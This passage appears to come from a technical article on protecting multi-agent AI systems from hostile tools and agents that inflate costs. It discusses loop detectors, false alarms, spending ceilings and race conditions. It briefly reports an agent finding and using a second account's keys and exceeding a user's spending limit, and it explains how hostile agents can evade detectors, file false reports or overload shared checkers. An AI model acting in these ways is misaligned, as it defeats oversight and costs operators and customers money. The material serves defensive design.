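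Detectors that look for repetition work only if a stuck agent visibly repeats itself. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that computes a fingerprint of each tool call from the tool's name and inputs. It compares the last 20 calls and catches a loop within three repetitions. If the inputs change slightly each time, the fingerprints change too and the detector misses the loop. If a detector compares outputs instead, a hostile tool can make a healthy run look repetitive by giving almost the same answer to different questions.

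*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious tools that varied their text, spread activity over several tools or tried to stay below a suspected threshold. These changes could hide a pattern, but the attacks still had to use input, output or calls to raise the bill. The software that runs the agent can count all three without interpreting the text.

### Who decides what counts as progress

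An overseer can check for a change in the environment, such as a passing test or a new file, instead of relying on an agent's claim that it has finished. The agent must not be able to alter the test or the records it uses. Park and Choi kept their simulated users on an isolated system and checked in every run that the agent could not reach them. The judging model's false acceptances disappeared on a second task, where the result itself showed whether the agent had succeeded. Independent measurement therefore matters most when success depends on something outside the text.

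Observed changes can also determine how much an agent may spend. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent a base budget of $0.10 per task and raised it to $0.13 or $0.16 only after the runtime had verified intermediate results. Reports from the model or its tools could not raise the budget. The agent solved 22 of 24 legitimate tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed ceiling of $0.10. Some of this gain may come from the larger budget alone, because the experiment did not test a fixed ceiling of $0.16. The verification requirement limits an attack that produces no verified results to the base amount.

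Verification does not determine who may define the task. The hostile customer in *OverServe* was authorized to set the task, and each extra check served the customer's stated request, but the company paid for the checks. When one party sets the task and another pays, the payer needs a limit that the task's wording cannot change.

### Alarms provoked on purpose

If a detector can stop agents, an attacker can try to stop them by triggering false alarms. The false-alarm rates in earlier sections came from runs in which nobody was trying to do this, so they do not apply to attacks. If an alarm sounds in 6.6% of ordinary healthy runs, an attacker who finds a reliable trigger may be able to make it sound in nearly 100% of a chosen victim's runs.

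A hostile agent could do harm by making false reports about other agents. Under the proposed Agent Status Protocol, a hostile E could report that a healthy B keeps timing out. If the orchestrator replaced B because of that report, B's unfinished chapter could be lost. Before replacing B, the orchestrator should check whether the runtime has a record of the calls that supposedly timed out.

A hostile participant can also attack the detector. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile content can cause false alarms and long delays in safety checks run by a language model, and that when agents share a checker, the delays hold up healthy agents too. An overseer has to decide in advance whether an agent may continue if its check doesn't finish. An attacker who overloads the check can avoid it if the agent is allowed to continue, or block legitimate work if the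 agent is stopped.

While a loop detector is still deciding whether an agent is stuck, the runtime can often restrict the agent instead of stopping it, by letting it read but not change anything and allowing it a small fixed number of further calls. Stopping a run permanently should require evidence that the suspected attacker did not supply. Giving each customer a separate queue and budget also helps keep alarms provoked in one customer's runs from delaying everyone else.

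### Why a spending ceiling survives deception

A hard spending ceiling, like any fixed ceiling, can be enforced without judging whether the work is useful. An agent can describe a pointless call as essential, but the call will still cost the same. The model provider measures usage on its own machines, outside the agent's reach. The runtime only has to add up the charges and refuse further calls at the limit.

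The experiments support this distinction between limiting an attack and recognising it. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, limits on tokens and calls bounded the cost but often failed to prevent the attack, which used as much of the allowance as possible. Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against combined limits on input, growth, calls and spending, which stopped all of them. They also built seven cases meant to get past individual limits. The most expensive of these cost $0.105 under a ceiling of $0.10, because the ceiling took effect only after the call that crossed it.

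The overshoot can be much larger when agents work in parallel. Suppose a team has spent $9 of a $10 budget, and ten agents check the balance at the same moment. Each finds $1 left and starts a call that costs $1, so the total reaches $19. To prevent this, before each call starts, the runtime must reserve the call's highest possible price in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. The first agent then gets the last dollar and the other nine have to stop.

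In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets and tested shared budget counters. A counter without protection against simultaneous use overshot in all 30 runs, while a correctly locked one never did. Reserving budget for a call can also make a runtime refuse calls that would have fit, because Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times what a call actually cost. For some reasoning models, the provider also charges for hidden text that the usual output limit doesn't cover, which makes the maximum price hard to know in advance.

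Khan's method assumes that the provider reports usage truthfully, and it covers only calls that pass through the budget. Agents should therefore not have access to other ways of paying, such as the keys to a second account that Codex found in one session. The bill in that case also exceeded the user's spending limit, so an overseer should test that a limit stops calls.

Even with a working spending ceiling on each task, an attacker can submit many tasks and waste the full amount allowed on each one. If the ceiling is $0.10, 10,000 hostile tasks a day would cost $1,000, so a company also needs a ceiling for each customer. Within a team, a hostile agent can use up a shared budget and leave honest agents with nothing. If the orchestrator gives each agent its own share, the hostile agent can waste only that share.

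A hostile agent can do some damage with almost no model calls. It can delete a file or send a harmful message with its first call, or start a background script that uses no tokens. It can also hold a lock and keep the rest of the team waiting. The waiting agents spend no money, so a spending ceiling will never end the deadlock, but a time limit measured by the runtime will.
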